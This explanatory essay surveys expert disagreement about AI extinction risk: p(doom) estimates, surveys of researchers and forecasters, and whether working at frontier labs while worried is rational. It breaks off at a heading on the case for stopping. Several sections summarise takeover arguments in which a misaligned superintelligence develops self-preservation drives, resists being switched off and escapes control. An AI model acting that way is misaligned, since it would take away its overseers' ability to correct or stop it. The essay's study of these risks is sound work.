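# Expert disagreement about AI extinction risk, and whether it is rational to race while concerned

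## The question and the terms it uses

People who study and build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause human extinction. Some put the chance near zero and others near certainty. Several of those with high estimates work for frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. One of them is Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the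 best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

A person can believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and still go to work building it, and this may not be inconsistent, mistaken or wrong. Critics cited by Axios doubt the motives behind the warnings and accuse Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of hyping their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit incumbents. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* took Hubinger at his word and described a trap rather than hypocrisy. It said nobody in the industry believes they can stop alone, because stopping leaves the frontier to whoever worries least. A moral critic could accept this and still object that developers have no right to expose everyone else to the danger. These complaints call for different kinds of evidence, but all of them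 depend on what the 10 percent is a probability of.

### Extinction, and disasters short of it

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes that people often treat as one. Human extinction means that every member of *Homo sapiens* is dead. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses its influence over civilization's future and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may survive and even prosper.

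The term "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A disaster that killed half the world's population would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild, because the loss of potential would not be permanent. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center that has since closed, sometimes used one label for threats to "earth-originating intelligent life", which includes AIs, and another for threats to humans. Under the broader label, human extinction would not count as an existential catastrophe if the AIs humans had built flourished.

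Extinction is also the hardest of these outcomes to argue for. People live in scattered places and varied circumstances, and some could adapt after almost any shock. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore say that an extinction argument must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and support each step separately. Evidence that AI could wreck a financial system or start a war supports only the early steps.

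The date and the condition matter as much as the outcome. Take an invented forecaster who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2036, and a 90 percent chance by 2060. If someone does build it, she expects an existential catastrophe to follow soon afterwards with probability 40 percent, and in half of those cases everybody dies. Leaving aside any danger from weaker AI, her numbers come out by multiplication (for extinction by 2036, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10):

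| Outcome | By 2036 | By 2060 | If someone builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 20% | 36% | 40% |
| Extinction | 10% | 18% | 20% |

She could truthfully tell one interviewer 10 percent and another 40. If a colleague also says 20 percent but means extinction by 2036, the two seem to agree, although he thinks that outcome is twice as likely as she does. People also often don't say whether their estimates assume that governments and companies will make a serious effort to prevent the disaster.

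Real estimates have these gaps. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in the same exchange as Hubinger of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which covers more outcomes than extinction alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that a 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", on the condition that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Such figures are informally called p(doom), a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and speakers often give neither a date nor a definition. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several, including a 10 to 25 percent chance of a "catastrophic outcome" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. That range looks like Hubinger's figure, but without a date, and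 without knowing whether the catastrophe leaves survivors, nobody can tell whether the two men agree.

### What kind of probability this is

A 10 percent risk of extinction from AI is a degree of belief. It is not a frequency, like an insurer's figure for house fires, because there are no past cases to count. The classic way to define a degree of belief is through betting. On the analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a person believes something to degree 10 percent if 10 cents is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. (Strictly, the stakes should be units of value to her, since a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one.) Nobody would be left to collect on a bet on extinction, so the usual solution is to ask what price the person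 regards as fair, whether or not she would place the bet.

Betting prices also show whether degrees of belief are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 25 percent chance and existential catastrophe only 20 percent by the same date. These numbers are inconsistent, because every extinction is an existential catastrophe. A bettor could sell him the extinction ticket for 25 cents and buy the catastrophe ticket from him for 20, leaving him down 5 cents. If everyone dies, the payouts cancel and he still loses the 5 cents. He loses the same amount if there is no catastrophe, and if humanity survives but permanently loses control, he owes a dollar more. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and they call degrees of belief coherent when they don't allow one.

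Coherence is a weak test, though, because a person could be coherent while feeling certain of something absurd. There is little else to check a p(doom) estimate against. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method for calculating one, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". A gut feeling can be sincere and can bear on what a person should do, but it deserves less trust than a measured rate.

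Taking a job at an AI company does not by itself show that someone is insincere about the risk of extinction. What people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe, so many combinations of belief and desire would produce the same choice. A critic who argues that nobody who really believed in a 10 percent chance of extinction would take the job is also assuming something about the employee's aims and about what she thinks her work changes.

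### Evidence, coherence and permission

Racing while concerned means helping to build frontier AI while believing that it carries a serious risk of extinction. Asking whether this is "rational" combines three questions: whether the belief fits the evidence, whether the action fits the actor's own beliefs and aims, and whether the action is morally permissible.

The essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* defines epistemic rationality as making one's beliefs more accurate, and instrumental rationality as achieving one's values. Philosophers draw a slightly different distinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), substantive rationality is responsiveness to reasons, including evidence, while structural rationality is coherence among a person's own attitudes. Someone who bets his life savings on a horse ignores strong reasons not to, but his attitudes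 may still be coherent. Some philosophers use "rational" only for coherence, so any disagreement over whether concerned developers are rational is partly about what the word means.

A person is most plainly incoherent when she intends an end, believes she will reach it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. A developer who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 percent would fit that description if she were set on keeping the risk as low as possible, believed this required her to stay out of the industry, and joined anyway. But she can hold the 10 percent estimate without meeting those conditions. She is estimating the total risk, while her choice depends on the marginal effect, the difference that one developer's participation makes to that total. If she thinks the risk is 10 percent without her company and 9.9 percent with it, joining serves the aim of keeping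 the risk low. If she thinks it is 10.1 percent with the company, she needs some other aim that outweighs the added danger, such as curing diseases sooner or getting rich. So the charge of inconsistency usually fails, or at least needs a premise that critics tend to leave out.

An action can meet that standard and still be one the person ought not to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes her tonic with petrol, believing it is gin. Her action fits her beliefs and her desire, but she ought not to drink it. The same entry imagines a madman who wants a nuclear war above all else and knows that a certain button will start one. He makes no error of fact, and pressing the button is coherent, but he should not press it.

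Much the same can happen in AI. An engineer may talk himself into believing, against the evidence, that AI cannot be dangerous. He then acts coherently when he builds it as fast as he can, but his belief is at fault. His colleague may have weighed the evidence well and be right that her company slightly lowers the risk, yet still have no right to do what she is doing. A campaigner who is 99 percent sure of extinction because of one alarming film wrongs nobody by handing out leaflets about it, but the belief is poorly founded.

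Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, poses the moral question most sharply by imagining a taxi driver at a rising bridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing the whole family in the car, and the family would refuse. Häggström notes that with AI, nobody knows the probability of disaster, the stakes are vastly greater, and the people at risk are not asked, as the taxi passengers are. He thinks all three differences call for more restraint. The larger stakes support restraint less clearly than he suggests, since the possible benefits grow along with the possible deaths, but the lack of consent is hard to dismiss.

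In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker answers such arguments by saying that people put others at risk whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu, so imposing a risk of death cannot be wrong in itself. That is true, and Häggström agrees, since he would ignore a probability of one in 10<sup>30</sup>. They still disagree about how large the risk is, what benefits would come from taking it, and whose agreement it requires.

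### The race and the racers

A race is competition in which each developer goes faster, or spends less on safety, because others might get ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) models it as a two-player game in which each side either cooperates by not racing or defects by racing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks.) In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". At the end of 2026, the leading developers are American. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers, including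 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance, which compete as fiercely with each other as with foreign rivals. Competitors can also emerge unexpectedly. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks it was among the three most popular on a large marketplace for AI models.

### From early warnings to the arguments of 2026

The worry that machines will escape human control is older than the AI industry. According to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and within a decade Norbert Wiener warned that they would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. The idea of a race came later. In a 1993 paper for NASA, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued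 that people would stop at nothing to be first to superintelligence because they stood to gain so much. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) list this desire for advantage among the standard reasons for thinking that such machines are coming, and add that the belief itself feeds the competition. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the extinction argument to a wide and influential readership.

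In 2023 many experts and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on AI experiments, which no government enacted. On May 30 of that year the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei among the signers, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Meta's leaders did not sign. One stated aim was to let people who took the danger seriously see how many others did. Because the statement contains no probability, date or policy, people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It showed that the heads of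 leading developers would publicly call extinction a risk, but not how large they thought the risk was.

Others read more agreement into it than there was. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" within two weeks. Fisher and Severini object that he overlooked deep divisions among them, including over whether AI would transform society at all. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed the pessimists as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". Hinton attributed the split between optimists and pessimists more to temperament than to technical disagreement.

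By the summer of 2026 the public argument had shifted to how fast AI should be developed. On July 28 employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about gaining the option to slow down. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On the same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented broad access to superintelligence as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). The resignation at Anthropic to which Hubinger was responding came in September. That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that he doubted any company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei then said that the industry needed to slow down, and Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could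 be". *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by November people in AI policy were openly asking whether it was too late to avert disaster. In the same week Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

### Four positions

Four answers to the question of what to do recur in this argument, and some people hold more than one of them.

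- **Stop:** governments should halt the development of superintelligence by international agreement, because no developer can make it safe and none will stop alone.
- **Take part while concerned:** since others will build the technology anyway, people who fear it do more good at the frontier than outside.
- **Prepare to slow down:** governments and companies should build the means of pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development, now, and decide later whether to use them.
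- **Do not slow down for this risk:** the danger of extinction is too small or too speculative to justify delaying what AI could do for people.

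## How likely AI researchers think extinction is, and why they differ

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts p(doom) below 0.01 percent, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can keep superintelligence under control forever, puts it at 99.9 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists both estimates, along with those of Yoshua Bengio (20 percent), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (46 percent) and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (more than 80 percent). The list shows a wide range of opinion, but not how common each view is. It includes only people who have made their views public, and people with extreme views have more reason to do that than people who have barely thought about the matter. Finding out what the field believes requires asking researchers who have not volunteered an opinion.

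### A median of 5 percent

AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its October 2023 survey produced the widely reported figure of 5 percent. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues. It offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

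Nearly every respondent answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

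| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

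The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. The mean for the question in the second row was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean for the 100-year version was 14.4 percent, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes as "extinction risk" although the question also covered disempowerment. So articles that report 5 percent and articles that report 14 or 16 percent may be describing the same survey.

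The median answer to the question in the third row was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question above it. It should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and much of the doubling probably comes from people's preference for round numbers. The median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once half the group answers 10 percent or more. That share was 47 percent for the broader question and 51 percent for the narrower one, a difference small enough to be chance.

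The means are harder to reconcile. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes had a mean of 9 percent, well below the 16 percent for the direct question. It should have had the higher mean, because respondents were to assume that very powerful machines would arrive, and extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome. People probably give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100 percent among five outcomes than when they are asked about it alone. Whatever the reason, the mean changes so much with the format that we can't tell from the survey whether the field's figure is nearer 5 percent or 10.

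None of the four questions is about extinction alone, and only one specifies a date. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that literal extinction may be a small part of what respondents had in mind, since some wrote about other disasters in their comments. The AI researchers' median of 5 percent is therefore for something close to an existential catastrophe, and the common summary that they see a 5 percent chance of human extinction overstates what they said.

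The median probability that respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, even though respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. If respondents worried mainly because they thought powerful AI was near, the mean should have gone up. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote its FAQ, so the best evidence of this kind dates from 2023, before most of the systems that people now argue about existed.

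Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. More than half of those asked also thought that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. It is therefore fairly ordinary for someone who builds AI to expect it to go well and still think it could end in catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate is still unusual because it covers only extinction within a decade, whereas the researchers who said 10 percent or more were considering a wider set of outcomes over a much longer time.

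### Objections to the survey

Several of the invited researchers objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that almost any result would look alarming if people were asked to assume high-level machine intelligence. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction named no mechanism that would cause it. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts gets some of its funding from organizations tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

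Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to only one of the four questions. The direct questions don't mention high-level machine intelligence, and their answers were at least as high. His refusal raises a more serious problem. If skeptics ignore the invitation and worried people accept it, the median will be too high however carefully the questions are worded. AI Impacts has a good answer to this. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10 percent said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence comes from the people who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little. AI Impacts found that their median was also 5 percent, so an influx of activists cannot explain the figure.

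That answer raises another problem, though, because the least engaged group, which included people who could not remember ever thinking about the subject, gave the same number as everyone else. Respondents may write five percent to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If so, the figure accurately reflects their attitude but is weak evidence about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, illustrated this worry in an experiment with members of the public. It asked college graduates for the probability of extinction in two ways. Some gave a number. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their answers were lower by a factor of almost a million. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who means one in a million would type 0 or 1 rather than 5, that many respondents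 gave 10 percent or more, and that it knows of no other experiment with this result. These are fair points, and the lightning version may have pushed people too low. But AI Impacts assumes that each person already has a figure in mind, and the graduates do not seem to have had one. AI researchers work with numbers all day, so their answers may depend less on the format. Giving them both versions would test this.

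Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought the survey would attract junior people who have time for such emails, and noted that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She was right that senior people respond less, as researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely as others to take part. But those who did take part answered much like everyone else. Among them, 59 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Grace and colleagues have no comparable check for the ethics conferences.

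Van Erven is right that the survey collected researchers' conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Katja Grace, defending the survey, claims less for it than the headlines did. She says it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern at all. People have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about it, and the survey is strong evidence against that.

### The worry researchers name first

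A larger survey seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London survey emailed to 99,516 people who had published AI papers, in June and July 2024. The stated response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses analyzed come to 4.3 percent of the people emailed. The researchers did not pay respondents and, unlike AI Impacts, did not compare them with the people who didn't respond.

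The team asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 free-text answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job loss. Existential risk was at 3.4 percent. The team presents this as a corrective to the attention that policymakers and the media give to long-term, speculative dangers.

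The 3 percent figure depends somewhat on how the answers were sorted. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0 percent, and "disempowerment" had another 1.0 percent. Adding all three gives at most 8.4 percent, which is still a small minority and about the same share as named misinformation. Some of those answers were probably about failures less severe than extinction, so the true share lies between 3 and 8.4 percent.

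That is consistent with a median of 5 percent, because people choose their greatest worry by some mixture of how likely a thing is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and whether they have already seen it happen. A researcher can give human extinction a 5 percent chance and still answer "deepfakes", which already exist. The AI Impacts respondents answered similarly. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, the spread of false information ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

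If the whole 5 percent were a chance that everyone dies, it would mean 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. Someone who fully believed that figure and ranked dangers by expected harm would be unlikely to put deepfakes first. Perhaps researchers don't rank dangers that way, have milder outcomes than extinction in mind, or aren't very confident in the 5 percent figure. The University College London survey had no question about probability, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton are more unusual for the priority they give to extinction than for thinking it could happen.

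O'Donovan and colleagues also object that when AI Impacts asks researchers for forecasts, it treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. This is a good objection to quoting a median by itself. It is a weaker objection to the full set of answers, which ranged from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism and which Grace and her co-authors describe as an unreliable guide to the truth.

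Smaller surveys are consistent with these results. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which 524 machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 2 percent to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36 percent of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, though calling an outcome plausible does not assign it a probability. Of 216 computer science professors surveyed in 2023, 72 percent were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17 percent were pessimistic.

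Neither of the two large surveys reports what the staff of frontier developers, the companies building the most capable systems, believe as a group. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and researchers in universities both gave a median estimate of 5 percent, but "industry" covers far more than the frontier developers, and industry researchers were less likely to respond.

### Forecasters, safety specialists and self-selected audiences

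In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute did ask about extinction alone and by a specific date. The participants were 88 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and several groups of experts, who read background material and debated one another before giving final answers. For the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, Grace and colleagues report a median of 0.38 percent among superforecasters, 3 percent among AI experts, 2 percent among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 percent among general specialists in existential risk.

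The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and the debate did not close the gap. Estimates differed far more within each group. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, and a couple went far lower. You could therefore infer rather little about someone's estimate from their group. Because there were so few AI experts, even their median is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 percent.

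Their median answers for nearer dates were much lower, at 0.02 percent by 2030 and 1.1 percent by 2050. Hubinger's figure for the coming decade is roughly ten times the median AI expert's 2022 estimate for a period almost three times as long. The four years of AI progress between the two estimates may or may not justify the difference. An outsider deciding what to believe would also need to consider the forecasters' track records and how to combine their estimates.

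People who work on the danger full time are at the other end of the range. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Here too, much depended on the wording. One respondent put extinction itself below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if no humans like us were around.

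| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

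People who think the risk is one in a thousand seldom make a career of preventing it and are unlikely to be invited to such a summit. The summit's median would therefore be far above the field's even if every attendee had reasoned perfectly from the information they had. So 25 percent is good evidence of what leaders in this line of work believe, but poor evidence about AI researchers in general. The leaders may still be right, since the process that selected them for being worried also selected them for being informed, and they have probably spent more time on the question than anyone else in the table.

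Self-selection can strongly affect survey results even when respondents have no special knowledge. Before a public event on AI and existential risk at Harvard University, attendees answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer was 50.5 percent, and the median fell in the band from 40 to 60 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from AI researchers' answers largely to who chose to attend, but also to changes in wording, the use of ranges instead of free numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. Selection could also affect any survey that most people ignore, though less dramatically.

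### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

Differences in wording and in who answers explain much of the variation between surveys, but they don't explain why two AI experts in the same tournament, who had read the same material, gave estimates that differed by a factor of hundreds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines which beliefs underlie such disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Two thirds came from academic researchers, 16 percent from industry and 9 percent from AI safety researchers.

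Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5, and Field looked at which answers went together. People who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They wanted powerful AI sooner. People who expected advanced systems to spontaneously develop drives toward self-preservation and control were more likely to say researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". On the statement about switching off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.3, close to the strongest possible disagreement, while academics averaged 2.9.

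These are tendencies more than camps. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, which is fairly weak, and many people gave mixed answers. In the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that those risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Both answers make sense for someone who thinks the risks deserve attention but get too much of it.

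Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety research. Only 21 percent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

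The data are consistent with that reading but give it little support. People who are already worried seek out safety research, so concern may produce familiarity. Field also recruited fellows of a safety program, and such programs attract people who know the terms and worry about the risk. Even taken at face value, the link is modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Knowing the term is also different from knowing the idea. Half the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, many more than knew the term for that prediction.

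A skeptic could equally argue that concern comes from not knowing how these systems work, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger sample, where people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9 percent and people who had thought little gave 5 percent. They decline to infer a cause from such differences. Thinking about a subject should improve people's judgment of it, but people who are already worried also have more reason to think about it.

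One part of Field's study could have separated the two explanations. He had each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rate the statements again. One text was an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, another was an alarming scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a third was a magazine article that mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction. If people were unconcerned because they didn't know the arguments, the first two should have raised their concern more than the third. Opinions hardly changed, and Field found no significant effect of any text. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, a little over twenty for each text, so a small effect would have gone unnoticed. Five minutes of reading is also too little to teach someone the arguments well. Still, this is the only randomized evidence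 in the study, and it doesn't support the ignorance explanation.

Much longer exposure to opposing arguments seems to have been little more effective. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together experts who disagreed about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the sources of their disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, report that months of structured discussion in small groups produced little convergence. The participants had ample opportunity to learn each other's arguments, so at least among people willing to spend months on the subject, the disagreement has some cause other than unfamiliarity. According to the paper, the participants differed mainly in their forecasts and in their ideas of how AI would lead to disaster, not in their morals.

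### Where the arguments part

Koçak and colleagues then looked for the same thing in public statements, which didn't require anyone's cooperation. They had language models extract what guests said about the risks of AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, dating from April 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises of five types: claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. When a speaker left a premise unstated, the models supplied it.

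This produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The researchers paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic argument by a different speaker, and had the models find where the two contradicted each other. They kept only the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. About 40 percent of these concerned cause and effect, 26 percent concerned forecasts, and 11 percent concerned value judgments. Only 19 percent concerned present facts, although facts were the most common kind of premise in the arguments.

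LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are at opposite ends of the p(doom) list, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and spread quickly through the industry, so that no single actor gets a lasting advantage. He expects good AI systems to protect people from bad ones, much as spam filters protect them from spam, because every past technology has led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more while rewriting itself, and that extinction would leave no chance to try again.

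Disagreements of this sort can produce enormous differences in the final probability, even if nobody gives an extreme estimate for any single step, because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong in turn. Suppose there are four: someone builds superintelligence, its goals conflict with ours, nobody notices in time, and nobody can stop it. A person who gives each step a 90 percent chance, given the ones before, ends up with 66 percent. A person who gives each 10 percent ends up with 0.01 percent, which is about LeCun's estimate.

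Yampolskiy and LeCun may differ partly because of how they think about risk over time. If control of superintelligence had a constant 1 percent chance of failing irrecoverably each year, the chance of disaster would be 63 percent over a century and more than 99 percent over five centuries. Yampolskiy argues that control has to last forever, so almost any steady yearly risk would make disaster nearly certain in his view. LeCun describes defenses that improve, which would presumably lower the yearly risk. They could agree about the next ten years and still give estimates of the overall risk at opposite ends of the scale.

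In the interviews, the most common pessimistic argument, made by twelve speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for humans. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others said that AI would lack the drives that could make it dangerous, because it is designed rather than evolved. This last point is very close to Field's division between tools and agents, though it comes from a different kind of evidence and a different method. How much people fear AI seems to depend heavily on whether they think of it as an artifact that does what its makers intend or as something that develops tendencies of its own.

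The podcast study also has limits. One host chose the guests, and people who do well in three-hour interviews are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. Values are the easiest thing to leave unsaid, and the models inferred more than 40 percent of the value judgments in the data. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests that the summaries are mostly accurate, but the reviewers did not check how the models classified the disagreements.

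Another, simpler reason values play so small a part is that judging how dangerous AI is means making a prediction, and people seldom need moral premises for that. When the same researchers examined arguments about AI companions, value judgments made up a third of the disagreements, because people were arguing over what counts as a real relationship. Whether to keep building AI at a given level of risk also depends on both predictions and values. Two people who both put the risk at 5 percent may disagree about what benefits would justify it, or about whether a slowdown would work. When AI Impacts asked its respondents which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose slower progress, 39 percent chose faster, and about a quarter chose the current speed.

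## The case for stopping

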